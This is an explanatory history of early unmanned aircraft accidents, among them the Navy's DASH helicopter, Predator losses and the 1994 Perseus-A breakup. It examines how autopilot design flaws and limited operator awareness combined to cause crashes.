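# Early unmanned aircraft accidents in which operator awareness and autopilot design failed together

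## How were early unmanned aircraft controlled?

People fly or supervise an unmanned aircraft remotely. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, the US armed services, NASA and their contractors lost a number of these aircraft when an automatic control system met a condition it could not handle and the people on the ground did not notice in time to correct the problem.

Engineers were building remotely controlled weapons as early as the First World War, according to *Crash Course* (Merlin, 2013), a NASA history of accidents involving remotely controlled aircraft. These weapons were crude and made only one-way trips. Better electronics in the 1950s made control systems reliable enough for aircraft that were supposed to come back. By the early 2000s the US military had five main types in service: the Army's Hunter and Shadow, the Pioneer of the Navy and Marine Corps, and the Air Force's Predator and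 Global Hawk. A Shadow weighed 330 pounds and cost $325,000, while a Global Hawk weighed more than 26,000 pounds and cost $20 million. Their controls differed just as much. In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Williams (2004) decided against pooling the accidents of the five types in one analysis because their operators did such different things.

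### The parts of the system

All five types had the same basic parts. Sensors on the aircraft measured its airspeed, altitude and heading, and the angle of its wings and nose. An autopilot used those measurements to move the controls. A radio link carried commands up to the aircraft and brought measurements, and often camera pictures, back down. The link was either direct or, when the aircraft was over the horizon, through a satellite. If the link dropped, the aircraft flew a lost-link profile, a route it followed by itself until contact returned.

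The ground control station, at the other end of the link, may be a room, a trailer or a single console. According to Merlin, the crew usually includes at least one pilot and one or more people who run the cameras and other equipment, and sometimes a mission coordinator and people who monitor the aircraft's systems. "Operator" here means anyone who flies or supervises the aircraft from outside it. Operators inside the station have no independent check on the aircraft, so they know only what its sensors measure, the link delivers and a screen shows.

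The autopilot works by feedback. The University of Illinois lecture *Introduction to Control* divides feedback into three steps: measure what the system is doing, compare that with what it should be doing, and act on the difference. Its example is a car's cruise control. If the driver sets 60 miles per hour and the car slows to 57 on a hill, the controller opens the throttle. It then measures the speed again and repeats the process until the driver turns it off.

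An aircraft autopilot does the same with more quantities. The FAA describes it as a system of servo actuators, which are motors that move the controls, and circuits that make the motors move by the right amount for the chosen task. *How it works*, an explainer from the American private pilots' association AOPA, compares an autopilot to a human pilot, whose eyes see the aircraft tip, whose brain works out a response and whose muscles carry it out. A hold mode is a setting that keeps one quantity at a chosen value. For example, altitude hold can keep the aircraft at 10,000 feet.

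An autopilot control loop depends entirely on its sensor. If the altimeter reads 200 feet too high, the autopilot will settle the aircraft 200 feet too low, and the display in the ground control station will show the altitude the operator asked for. The loop can also act only through the controls its designers connected to it, so an altitude hold that works by raising and lowering the nose cannot compensate for a failing engine.

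Control loops can also sit inside other loops, and control arrangements differ in which loop the operator handles. Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, inventoried 15 systems and described the chain. To reach a given place, an aircraft must fly a certain heading. To change heading it must turn, to turn it must bank, and to bank it must roll, which happens when the ailerons (hinged surfaces on the wings) move. A person can take over at any point in this chain and leave everything below it to automation. For example, an operator who clicks on a map does not have to think about bank angles.

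Automation limits which controls the operator can use. An operator who can command only an altitude, for example, cannot choose how steeply the aircraft climbs to it. Designers therefore have to guess in advance which emergencies will require finer controls. Williams traces this view of the problem to 1972 research on cockpit controls.

### Four ways of flying from the ground

The most direct method was for an external pilot to stand beside the runway and steer the aircraft by sight. The Hunter, a twin-engine Army reconnaissance aircraft with a 29-foot wingspan, took off and landed this way. The pilot used a control box much like a model-aircraft hobbyist's, with joysticks that moved the control surfaces with very little automation in between. Once the Hunter had climbed away, an internal pilot in the ground control station took over and set altitude, heading and airspeed with knobs. The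 external pilot took control again for landing, and a hook under the aircraft caught cables stretched across the runway. The Pioneer also needed an external pilot, although aboard ship it could land by flying into a net.

External pilots had to mentally reverse every sideways correction when the aircraft was flying towards them, a problem that pilots in cockpits do not have. Moving the stick to the right rolls the aircraft towards its own right wing. When the aircraft is flying away, its right is also the pilot's right, so it moves in the same direction as the stick. When it is flying towards the pilot, its right wing is on the pilot's left, so the same stick movement sends it to the pilot's left. An aircraft landing near its pilot is flying towards the pilot just before it touches down, when it is low and there is little time to correct a mistake.

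Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, considered this reversal probably the main reason external pilots had so much trouble, especially with landing. Landing accounted for more human-factors accidents than any other cause in both the Hunter and the Pioneer. However, a 2005 Air Force study found no unusual number of landing accidents in the same kinds of aircraft. Williams later suggested that the results differed because the earlier figures included training flights, while the Air Force's came mostly from operations, where the pilots may have had more experience. If so, practice largely overcomes the reversal, which seems plausible because hobbyists learn to do the same thing. But Williams wrote that this still needed research, and that fatigue and stress might also matter.

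Redesigning the controls was difficult. Williams describes a 2004 project in which the engineers Quigley, Goodrich and Beard tried several replacements for the hobbyist's box. Pilots responded fastest with a small hand-held model that they tilted and the real aircraft copied, but it did not eliminate the reversal. A screen showing the aircraft from behind did eliminate it, but pilots had to refocus constantly between the screen and the sky. Spoken commands such as "go north" also removed the confusion, because north is the same for everyone, but the voice system was slower and less reliable.

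The Predator's pilot sat in a ground control station and flew with a joystick and rudder pedals, watching the picture from a nose camera with a 30-degree field of view. Williams thought the Predator was the only one of the five military types with controls that resembled those of an ordinary aircraft. Left and right never reversed for the pilot, because the camera showed the view from the aircraft.

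Unlike the external pilot's stick, which set the position of the control surfaces, the Predator's stick gave targets to a computer. Moving it sideways commanded an angle of bank, and moving it forward or back normally commanded a rate of climb or descent. The computer then worked out how to produce them. A Predator pilot who seemed to be flying by hand was therefore using an automatic system, and some autopilot settings changed which targets the stick gave.

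Shadow operators controlled the aircraft through computer menus rather than with a stick. A launcher put the aircraft into the air and an automatic system landed it. During flight, the operator selected altitude, heading and airspeed from the menus and followed the aircraft as a symbol on a moving, north-up map, with no view out of the aircraft. During a landing, the crew in the station could not see the Shadow and received no sensor picture from it, so an observer outside had to tell them that it had touched down before they sent the command to stop the engine. Williams said that people "commanded" such aircraft rather than flying them in the usual sense, and argued that the operator's real task was to issue commands and check that the aircraft had accepted and followed them.

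Planners programmed the Global Hawk's entire flight in advance, including taxiing, takeoff and landing. According to an accident board report from 2000, which Williams quotes, negotiations over targets and routes could begin 270 days before a flight, and once the targets were final the planners needed another three to five weeks to write and check the plan. During the flight the crew watched the aircraft's status and ran its sensors. They could send it a new heading, altitude or speed with a mouse and keyboard, or select another mission, but they had no stick or throttle.

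Kurt Carraway, a former Global Hawk instructor, recalled at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018) that the training unit spent much more time on the aircraft's logic than on landing technique, because the aircraft landed itself. Operators who did not understand that logic would find it very hard to predict what the aircraft would do after a fault. Its response might depend on a line of the mission plan that someone else had written weeks earlier.

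The four methods overlapped. All 15 systems in the 2007 inventory could follow programmed waypoints, and control of a single Hunter flight could pass from an external pilot to knobs to a programmed route and back.

Engineers and air forces often reduce these methods of control to two terms. In human-in-the-loop control, a person makes the corrections, such as moving the stick when they see the aircraft drifting. In human-on-the-loop control, the machine makes the corrections, while a person sets the goals, watches, and steps in if something looks wrong. Merlin gives the two Predator models, the MQ-1 and the larger MQ-9, as examples of the first and the Global Hawk as an example of the second. The terms describe a task at a given moment better than a whole aircraft. A Predator pilot who switches on airspeed hold, for example, still steers by hand but only supervises the speed.

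### What counts as a joint failure

A supervisor has to know what is going on, which is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Merlin attributes accidents to breakdowns at each level.

An operator can reach the first level of awareness without reaching the second or third. In an invented example, an unmanned aircraft is cruising on altitude hold when its engine begins to lose power. The autopilot raises the nose to maintain altitude, and the aircraft slows down, but the altitude on the operator's screen does not change. An operator who reads that the airspeed has dropped from 80 knots to 70 has reached the first level. The second level is understanding that the engine is failing and that the aircraft is slowing because the autopilot is holding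 altitude. The third is realising that the wings will soon stall, meaning that they will stop producing enough lift, and that the aircraft will then fall.

Awareness alone would not save this aircraft. When automation fails to contain a problem, the operator has four things to do:

- notice that something is wrong;
- diagnose what it is;
- take control from the automation;
- make the right correction.

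If an engine problem slows an aircraft in altitude hold, the operator has to notice the falling airspeed, trace it to the engine, switch off altitude hold and lower the nose before the aircraft stalls. A slow diagnosis leaves less time for the correction, and taking control can also be slow. Williams reports that switching off the autopilot on the early Predator meant working through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. There is also evidence that people who work alongside automation become worse at noticing its errors and at taking over by hand.

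A joint failure is a loss in which the automation failed to contain a problem and the operators could not detect, diagnose or correct it in time. In the invented case, an altitude hold built to lower the nose below a certain speed might have prevented the loss despite the operator's inattention. A quick operator could also have made up for the crude autopilot.

Many losses were not joint failures of operator awareness and autopilot design. For most of the aircraft types that Williams reviewed, mechanical or electrical breakdowns played a part in more accidents than human error did. A faulty fuel nozzle led to the engine failure behind one Global Hawk accident, and enemy action accounted for a few of the Pioneer losses. A landing that an external pilot misjudges while flying by hand is not a joint failure either, since there was hardly any automation to fail. Accidents in which a part breaks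 and the display gives the crew no clear sign of it are harder to classify. Williams allowed such accidents to count under both the aircraft and human factors, so the published totals for "mechanical" and "human" causes cannot be read directly as a count of joint failures.

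## What could remote operators not see or feel?

The standard version of the US Navy's QH-50 DASH (Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter) sent no measurements back to its operators. Destroyers carried it to drop torpedoes on submarines far from the ship. Gyrodyne, a Long Island company, developed it from a one-man helicopter by replacing the pilot with automatic controls, and it first deployed on a destroyer in January 1963. By June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of the 746 built, according to the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *The DASH Weapon System*. The foundation preserves the manufacturer's history and thinks the Navy was wrong to give the aircraft up.

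### Two controllers, one of them indoors

Two operators, whom the Navy called controllers, shared each flight. The deck controller stood beside the hangar, where he could see the helicopter, and handled takeoff and landing. He had one knob for altitude, another for heading, and a stick. Close to the ship, the helicopter moved in the direction he pushed the stick, whichever way its nose pointed, so he avoided the left-right reversal that later troubled external pilots.

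The second controller sat in the combat information centre (CIC), the room inside the ship that collected its radar and sonar information. Once the helicopter was on its way, he set his own dials to its commanded speed, heading and altitude, and took over on a signal. He steered until the helicopter's radar position matched the submarine's sonar position, released the torpedoes and flew the helicopter back to the deck controller.

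The altitude readout and heading pointer on the CIC controller's panel showed only the values he had commanded, according to equipment descriptions reproduced by the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation. A reading of 500 feet meant that the knob was set to 500, but the aircraft could be at a different altitude. His only independent source of information was radar, which gave range and bearing but not altitude.

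To find out whether the helicopter was responding, the operator had to command a change and watch for the radar echo to move. Even then, a drift off track might be caused by a fault or just a change of wind. The operating manual, in Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *Emergency Procedures*, recommended flying an identification pattern and checking whether the echo followed it.

An echo that vanished was harder to interpret. The helicopter might have dropped below the radar horizon or hit the water, or the echo might simply have faded. The controller was to immediately command a climb and a turn towards the ship, note the time and last position, and plot where the helicopter should be on its way home. He was to keep sending commands until it had had time to return. If no echo appeared, the ship could start a search. The manual also forbade any attempt to land from the CIC, even if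 the deck controls had failed.

### When the stabilisation or the radio failed

The helicopter could fly this way because its feedback loops were on board. Gyroscopes measured its roll, pitch and heading, and a barometric sensor measured altitude from air pressure. An amplifier combined these measurements with the radioed commands and drove the motors that moved the controls. The CIC readout showed the commanded altitude, which was close to the real altitude while this equipment worked. If the altitude control failed, the helicopter climbed or sank but the readout stayed the same.

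A deck controller had some chance of saving a helicopter that began climbing by itself. According to the manual, he should turn the altitude knob down until the climb stopped, below zero if necessary. From then on the knob directly set the angle of the rotor blades, and therefore the lift, instead of an altitude. A crewman marked the dial settings at which the helicopter began to rise and to sink, and the controller worked between the two marks to bring it down. The settings differed by only about 30 feet. The method depended on seeing the helicopter change direction, which a CIC controller could not do.

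Early on, vibration under full load disrupted the altitude sensor, several helicopters crashed, and the Navy grounded the first batch of 80 in June 1963. *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles, attributes 27 crashes in the first two months of service to unsolved faults in the automatic stabilisation and control system. The Navy had rushed the helicopter's testing because the destroyer refits were ahead of schedule.

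If a ship's crew had wired the compass connection wrongly, the helicopter's directional gyroscope aligned 180 degrees out, giving the automation a false heading. On leaving the deck, the helicopter turned to face the opposite way, and then rolled right when the controller commanded left. A check before launch could catch the fault, because a left-turn command should extend a particular brake on the lower rotor. Correcting it in flight required a ten-step procedure that included unplugging a cable and turning the controller's compass card by hand while the ship held a steady course.

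When the helicopter lost its radio signal, its response depended on a switch. In the "memory" setting, it kept flying at its last commanded altitude, heading and airspeed. Under normal control, it levelled out and hovered without correcting for wind, so it drifted. Neither response brought it home, unlike the lost-link profiles of later aircraft. It carried enough fuel to fly for about an hour and three-quarters with torpedoes aboard, and it could not glide to a landing if the engine stopped.

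### Why did the Navy lose so many?

In *Past Informs the Present*, a 2022 column in a Navy helicopter journal, retired Navy captain George Galdorisi attributed 80 percent of the losses to the lack of feedback and the helicopter's weak radar signature. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation instead attributes 80 percent to electronic failures on the ship or the aircraft, 10 percent to controller error, 5 percent to enemy action and 5 percent to the engine or airframe.

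Other writers mostly agree with the foundation. The NHA Historical Society, which covers naval helicopters, attributes more than 80 percent to single-point electronic failures, in which one part with no backup fails. Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026) gives nearly the same split. Roger Connor, the Smithsonian's curator of vertical flight, named both electronic malfunctions and operator error in Air & Space's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War*, but gave no proportions. Defense Media Network gives Galdorisi's figure in almost identical words, so it is not independent support for him.

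The foundation credits its figures to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, but does not identify the document. The GAO reviewed the programme in *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970), but the report's public summary has no breakdown of losses. The Navy should have had the information needed for one, since it held a formal investigation whenever a ship lost a DASH, according to Pappas's *UAV Lessons Learned* (2010). Neither Galdorisi nor the foundation cites those investigations, and no available figure resolves the question.

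The two versions probably describe many of the same accidents. If an altitude sensor failed 20 miles out, an electronic fault started the accident and the lack of feedback kept the controller from noticing. Investigators would also have had trouble telling the causes apart, because the helicopter sent back no measurements. A failed sensor or a controller who flew too low could make the echo disappear in the same way. Some of the losses attributed to "electronic failures" may therefore have been unexplained.

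There is some direct evidence that the Navy lost working helicopters because operators lacked information. From 1965 it fitted some helicopters with television cameras to spot gunfire off Vietnam, a transponder (a radio device that makes an aircraft easier to track) and a link that sent back measurements. The foundation reports that the controller could see from the television picture that the helicopter was following commands, but did not know where it was. Pappas writes that many ordinary DASH helicopters disappeared beyond the radar horizon after the Navy's aviation bureau declined to buy transponders at $2,500 each. Naval Gazing puts the price of a helicopter at $100,000, so a transponder would have added about 2.5% to the price.

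But the missing feedback cannot easily explain the whole loss rate. Pappas gives one loss per 100 flight hours in the US Atlantic fleet and one per 117 in the Pacific fleet, compared with more than 650 hours per loss in Japan's navy, which had about 20 of the helicopters. If the Japanese aircraft had the standard controls, something else made a large difference, plausibly maintenance and training. Japanese ships made shorter deployments, and US maintenance crews became less skilled over time.

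American controllers had little preparation for emergencies. Most were junior officers with no flying background, and their training included only 8 to 12 hours of actual flight. In September 1970, Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson complained to the Chief of Naval Operations that controllers left the programme after about two years and were taught about emergencies only in classroom lectures, with no simulator for practice. His letter, reproduced in the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH*, defends the aircraft, so he had a motive to blame its management. Still, a controller who had never practised with a vanished echo would have found it hard to tell which of its three explanations was right.

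The Navy had planned for one loss every 24 flight hours, and DASH did well by that standard. A helicopter that dropped torpedoes in wartime could be cheap and expendable. But peacetime training took many more flights than planners had assumed when they compared its cost with that of rockets, and the losses became unacceptable.

### What NASA's pilots found in 1973

NASA pilots found it stressful when they began flying a model of the F-15 fighter from the ground, even though they had much more information than a DASH controller. The unpowered model was three-eighths the size of the real aircraft and weighed 2,500 pounds. NASA used it to study stalls and spins without risking a test pilot. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and the pilot flew it from a ground cockpit with ordinary flight instruments and a picture from a forward-pointing television camera.

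Einar Enevoldson made the first flight on 12 October 1973, flying for nine minutes without a fault. Researchers expected a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute, typical for a test flight with the pilot aboard, but recorded 130 to 140. Enevoldson said that without the physical sensations of flight he felt detached from the aircraft. His workload went up, and time seemed to pass faster. Merlin reports that when Enevoldson later re-enacted the flight in a simulator running at 1.5 times real speed, the pace felt the same as on the day.

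Enevoldson suggested speeding up the simulator for other pilots too. Bill Dana trained on the simulator at 1.4 times real speed before making the fourth flight that December, and he agreed that the faster speed was more realistic. He found the model a little harder to control than the simulator. In a real research aircraft he worried until launch and then settled down, but with the model he was calm until launch and then tense until the flight ended.

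This evidence is thin because it comes from two pilots, and the heart readings come from one man on the first flight of a new aircraft, flown in a new way. Novelty alone could have raised his pulse. The compressed sense of time is more persuasive because Dana also recognised it. It matters for joint failures because operators would seem to have less time to deal with a problem. A simulator running at normal speed would make that task feel easier than it was in flight.

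### What later ground control stations left out

The Predator's 30-degree nose camera covered one-twelfth of the horizon. A pilot in a cockpit can turn to look at a wing or a storm building to one side, but the Predator's pilot had to turn the aircraft or rely on another camera. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Endsley said that sensors often point away from the direction of flight, that their pictures lack detail, and that operators have difficulty telling where the aircraft is and which way it is facing.

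Ordinary ground control stations also gave operators no sound or motion from the aircraft. Pilots on board can hear an engine falter and often feel the airframe shake as the wings approach a stall, even when they aren't looking at a particular instrument. Remote operators had to find the same information on a screen. In the 1990s, however, the builders of NASA's X-36 research aircraft designed its ground cockpit to restore some of these cues.

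Satellite links delayed both the pilot's commands and the video from the aircraft. A communications satellite that stays above one point on the Earth is about 22,000 miles up, so a radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to it and back down. A command makes that trip to reach the aircraft, and the video showing its effect makes the same trip back, so the pilot sees no result for at least half a second. Signal processing and video compression could bring the total delay to a second or longer. An aircraft flying at 80 knots covers about 135 feet in one second.

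The delay makes it easy to overcorrect. Suppose the nose rises and the pilot pushes the stick forward. The picture does not change yet, so the pilot pushes further. By the time the nose appears to drop, the pilot has already pushed too far, and then pulls back too late and too hard. Each swing can be larger than the one before.

On 11 December 2003, a software fault abruptly pitched a Predator's nose up. The pilot overcorrected, and the aircraft swung up and down until it exceeded its limits and crashed. The Air Force called this operator error in Air Combat Command's *Officials release Predator accident report* (2004), but the software fault also contributed. The report does not mention link delay, and pilots can overcorrect without it, so the crash illustrates the danger of overcorrection but does not show that delay was the cause.

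### Weather outside the picture

On 17 September 2002 a Predator crashed in bad weather in southern Afghanistan. The pilot had mistakenly flown it into a cloud and lost communication with it, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics RQ-1K Predator 96-3024, Tuesday 17 September 2002*. This brief, user-submitted entry has no details of what the pilot could see, what the autopilot did or why the link failed, so it supports little more than the point that a remote pilot can fly into weather by mistake.

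The Air Force did a deeper investigation of a similar loss on 24 September 2015, when a Predator accidentally entered cloud just as its satellite link briefly dropped. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Predator Accident Report Released* lists complacency, a breakdown in the crew's visual scan, and unforecast, rapidly worsening weather as contributing factors.

The aircraft's skin was already below freezing, so ice formed on it in the cloud. The ice and turbulence led to a stall. The stalled aircraft could not hold its satellite link, so the crew lost their instruments at the same time. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, they received one more sample of data, which showed that the aircraft was pointing steeply down and had lost about 10,000 feet of altitude. More than an hour later, video from another aircraft confirmed the crash.

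Remote pilots could misread the weather even when they had a picture of it. In another Predator loss, the pilot mistook a layer of cloud for haze and then missed the thickening cloud, rain and lightning ahead, Air Force Times reported. The aircraft hit turbulence, and lightning struck it or passed very close. A pilot on board might also have mistaken the cloud for haze, but would probably have felt the first turbulence.

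A link could also fail in only one direction. During the descent of another Predator, the crew's video and measurements deteriorated while their commands still reached the aircraft. Stall warnings appeared on a display that was no longer reliable. The aircraft never began its emergency route and continued to respond to the controls. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, the pilot's commands then rolled and yawed it to the left and into an unrecoverable spin. For those last minutes, the crew were in much the same position as a DASH controller in the CIC, able to send commands but not to see their effects.

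## Why did Perseus-A break up while its crew was watching?

Four people in the ground control station watched measurements and camera pictures from Perseus-A, information that a DASH controller lacked. They still lost the aircraft on 22 November 1994 because one failing sensor misled both the autopilot and the crew.

Perseus-A was a light, slow aircraft with a 59-foot wing, built to study the ozone layer. Its maker, Aurora Flight Sciences, was a five-year-old Virginia company that grew out of a human-powered aircraft project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The aircraft was designed to reach 82,000 feet, where the air is too thin for an ordinary piston engine, so it carried liquid oxygen, which its engine mixed with fuel and recycled exhaust. A truck towed it into the air from a dry lakebed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and it glided back with the engine off. Aurora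 built two. The one that broke up cost $1.5 million and was on its 16th flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Finds Cause of Craft's Wreck* (1994).

Aurora's president, John Langford, complained that the programme's budget was too small to pay for testing the aircraft and its parts in wind tunnels and other ground facilities, which made problems in flight more likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Troubled Skies for a High-Flying Aircraft* (1994), published before investigators had found the cause of the breakup, reported that a faulty sensor had already ended one flight by falsely warning of a fuel leak.

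### The flight

The ground control station was a modified trailer. A flight director was in charge, a flight engineer monitored the aircraft's systems, and a primary and a backup pilot shared the flying. An external pilot handled takeoff and landing. Merlin reconstructs what happened from the mishap investigation report and Aurora's flight test report.

Wind delayed the takeoff by four hours. Following normal procedure, the crew left both autopilots off until the airspeed and airflow readings looked reasonable. They then set one autopilot to hold airspeed and the other to hold the angle of bank. The first also controlled pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. Between 3,000 and 5,000 feet, the aircraft flew through the worst turbulence the pilot had seen on any Perseus flight. He completed a planned stall test and began the climb towards 77,000 feet.

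The climb slowed noticeably at about 26,000 feet, and the backup pilot took over at 30,000 feet. The flight engineer began to doubt that they would reach the target. The wind at 36,000 feet exceeded the test range's safety limits, and the headwind was strong enough to push the aircraft backwards over the ground. The flight engineer then saw that the engine was too hot, which was reason enough to abandon the climb. The pilot reduced the throttle and began a descent that included a normal engine shutdown.

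As Perseus-A came down through 34,000 feet, it began to move slightly up and down. The crew, who were concentrating on getting through the band of wind and making progress over the ground, did not notice. Meanwhile, the indicated airspeed rose from 52.5 to 62.4 knots. Indicated airspeed reflects the pressure of the oncoming air, which determines how close an aircraft is to stalling or overloading its structure. Perseus-A was now slightly above its 61-knot limit for manoeuvring, though still below its absolute limit of 71 knots, and the up-and-down movement was growing.

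Eventually everyone in the trailer could see that something was wrong. The pilot slowed the aircraft, and the flight director ordered both autopilots off. The flight engineer asked whether he should set the vertical gyro's inputs to the autopilots to zero, which would have removed the faulty signal, but the flight director said no.

The backup pilot, who was flying, asked the primary pilot to help with the switches. The primary pilot turned off the heading autopilot and then the airspeed autopilot. The airspeed dropped suddenly from 59.1 to 56.1 knots, and he turned the airspeed autopilot back on.

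The aircraft's nose swung up and then down. The left wing dropped in an accelerated stall, which happens at a higher speed than an ordinary stall because the wing is producing extra lift in a hard manoeuvre. At one point the aircraft banked at 80 degrees. As it pulled out of the resulting dive, the load broke the centre section of the wing, and both wings came off. The Los Angeles Times reported that the aircraft was travelling at 92 miles per hour (about 80 knots) when the wing separated.

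The primary pilot then took over the controls and tried to recover from a spin, unaware that the aircraft had broken up. A NASA safety officer in another control room activated the flight termination system, and a parachute lowered what was left of the fuselage to the ground.

### How the gyro misled the autopilot

A vertical gyro contains a spinning wheel that keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it. The gyro measures pitch and bank from the angle between the wheel and the aircraft. In this gyro, the electric motor that kept the wheel spinning received its current through brushes, contacts that rub against the rotating part. The investigators found these brushes excessively worn and named them as the probable cause of the gyro's failure.

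Engineers had known for half a century that brushes could wear out quickly at altitude. Moberly and Johnson (1959), in *The effect of variable high-altitude humidity on the wear of nondusting brushes*, recall that when bombers began flying above 20,000 feet early in the Second World War, the carbon brushes in their generators could wear away completely in an hour. The brushes need moisture from the air to maintain a lubricating film, and high-altitude air has very little. Dry air may also have worn the brushes in Perseus-A's gyro motor, although that motor is much smaller than a bomber's generator and its housing might have protected it. The investigators took the possibility seriously enough to advise Aurora to reconsider using brushed motors at high altitude.

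The autopilot that controlled pitch used four measurements: angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), airspeed, pitch rate (how fast the nose is rising or falling) and pitch itself. It subtracted each measurement from a reference value to get an error, multiplied the errors by numbers called gains, and used the results to move the horizontal control surfaces, the throttle or both. For the control surfaces, a simplified version is:

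command = K₁ × (angle-of-attack error) + K₂ × (airspeed error) + K₃ × (pitch-rate error) + K₄ × (pitch error)

The gains on Perseus-A changed with altitude and airspeed, but the gain on pitch was comparatively large, and a larger gain gives an error more influence over the command. The autopilot did not check whether the pitch measurement was believable or cap its size, and it could move the control surfaces as far as they would go.

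An invented example with only the pitch term shows why this was dangerous. Suppose that

command = K × (target pitch − measured pitch)

with K = 1.5 and a target of 2 degrees nose-up. A positive command raises the nose, a negative one lowers it, and the nose stops moving when the command is zero. If the gyro reads 10 degrees too high, the autopilot responds like this:

| True pitch | Gyro reading | Command |
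|---|---|---|
| 2° | 12° | 15° nose-down |
| −3° | 7° | 7.5° nose-down |
| −8° | 2° | zero |

The aircraft starts at exactly the right pitch, and the false reading alone produces a 15-degree nose-down command. The nose falls until the gyro reads 2 degrees. The true pitch is then 8 degrees below the horizon, but the autopilot has no error left to correct. A display connected to the same gyro would also show 2 degrees, the value the operator had asked for.

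Lowering the gain K to 0.3 would reduce the first command to 3 degrees nose-down, but the aircraft would still settle at minus 8 degrees. Limiting the control surface to 5 degrees of movement would also slow the dive without changing that final angle. Both changes would give the operator more time, but only rejecting or correcting the false reading would remove the error.

The pilot's stick would not help much either. If the pilot adds 3 degrees of nose-up command, the aircraft settles at a true pitch of minus 6 degrees, where the autopilot's 3 degrees of nose-down command cancels it. That raises the nose by only 2 degrees, and getting back to the proper pitch would take 15 degrees of stick. Perseus-A had a similar problem. Merlin reports that while the autopilot was on, the stick had an insignificant effect on the elevator compared with the pitch signal.

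In the actual failure, the gyro's reading was erratic rather than off by a constant 10 degrees, and the aircraft swung instead of settling. In the example, an error that alternated between 10 degrees too high and 10 degrees too low would move the settling point back and forth between minus 8 and plus 12 degrees, and the autopilot would keep steering toward it.

The motors that move control surfaces can also move only so fast. When commands change faster than the motors can follow, the surfaces lag, and the late corrections can make the next swing larger, as link delay can for a pilot on the ground. The investigators said the large commands made Perseus-A vulnerable to this loss of stability. The other three measurements would have counteracted a steep dive, but a strong, false pitch signal opposed them.

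### What the crew could see

The same gyro fed the attitude display, which showed the pilots the aircraft's pitch and bank, and the erratic readings appeared there during the flight. The pilots' main screen, the middle of three stacked screens, was a head-up display that laid flight information over the picture from the aircraft's cameras. It disagreed with the attitude display, and the investigators considered this mismatch a clear indication that the gyro was failing.

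But the pilots had little faith in the attitude display because it updated slowly, so odd behaviour on it would have looked like another display problem. The screens were also far enough apart that the pilots tended to concentrate on the middle one, which made it hard to compare the two pictures. A more trustworthy display might have alerted them to the faulty gyro, although it would also have shown false pitch readings.

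The crew's control panel had only a few warnings, mostly for catastrophic engine failures, and none for a failed sensor. The flight director and flight engineer could call up more data, but only as tables of numbers, and they could view only one of the ten pages at a time. The tables did not show the limits for each value, so the reader had to remember them.

The crew was also distracted. The engine was overheating, and the wind threatened to carry the aircraft out of the test range. Both problems needed someone's attention, but all four people became absorbed in the aircraft's path over the ground, including the flight engineer, whose job was to monitor its systems.

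Data showing the motion caused by the gyro were available for about eight minutes before the breakup, but the crew recognised that they had an autopilot problem only in the last 45 seconds. The eight-minute figure probably overstates how much useful warning they had. The first movements were slight, and the aircraft had flown through severe turbulence earlier that day, so the crew could easily have mistaken a small oscillation for rough air. The investigators also had time to study the recorded data. They confirmed the cause by recreating the flight in a simulator, and NASA announced it a month after the accident, the Los Angeles Times reported.

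The last 45 seconds went badly for a different reason, which was poor communication among the crew. The trailer had no intercom, so the flight director had to speak over the background noise to a pilot who sat with his back to him. The team had not agreed on exact words for changing the autopilot settings in an emergency. The primary pilot, reaching across to help with the switches, had to guess what the flight director wanted.

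Merlin gives more than one explanation for the decision to turn the airspeed autopilot back on. The aircraft seemed to steady with its wings level just before the pilots lost control, which encouraged them to think its pitch control was working. The primary pilot also thought that the flight director wanted the airspeed autopilot on, and the sudden loss of airspeed may have made the decision feel urgent. These explanations are compatible, and all depend on the pilots not knowing that the gyro had failed, which would have been an obvious reason to leave that autopilot off.

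The flight director did not find out in time to reverse the decision. The station had no indicator showing which autopilots were on. The only way to tell was to look at the switches, and he could not see them from his seat.

The team had not practised anything like this either. Aurora had written emergency procedures only for takeoff. Managers assumed that the crew would recognise a problem and have time to work out a response. They planned to develop more emergency procedures from test flights with parts of the control system degraded, but they gave those flights a low priority and scheduled them for some time after the attempts at maximum altitude. The team had discussed possible failures only informally, and never with everyone present.

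### Would one change have been enough?

Leaving the airspeed autopilot off was the simplest thing that could have changed the outcome. The aircraft could fly without it, since the crew routinely took off that way. The drop to 56.1 knots was not obviously an emergency, because the aircraft had been flying at 52.5 knots before the crew sped it up. But the pilot would have had to steady an aircraft that was already swinging, at high altitude, with a narrow range of safe speeds and a wrong attitude display. It is unclear from the accident record whether he would have managed it. Either way, leaving the autopilot off would be an unreliable safeguard, because it depends on a good decision in the last few seconds.

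An indicator showing the autopilot settings would have let the flight director see the mistake. However, it would not have helped during the seven minutes before anyone suspected the autopilot, and he would still have had to make himself heard. An intercom and agreed commands would have improved the crew's response but would not have made it start any sooner.

A sensor warning would have had a better chance of preventing the break-up. The flight engineer thought of cutting out the vertical gyro within the last 45 seconds, without a warning to prompt him. If a light had come on several minutes earlier, he would probably have had the same idea with time to explain it. The postponed tests also help explain the flight director's refusal, because they left the team with little experience of how the aircraft behaved in a degraded control mode.

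The most promising change was to have the control system check the gyro automatically. Aircraft designers commonly did this by fitting three sensors of the same kind and having the computer ignore any sensor whose reading differed from the other two. Extra gyros cost money and add weight, and Perseus-A was a cheap aircraft designed for a payload of only 110 pounds, later raised to 220.

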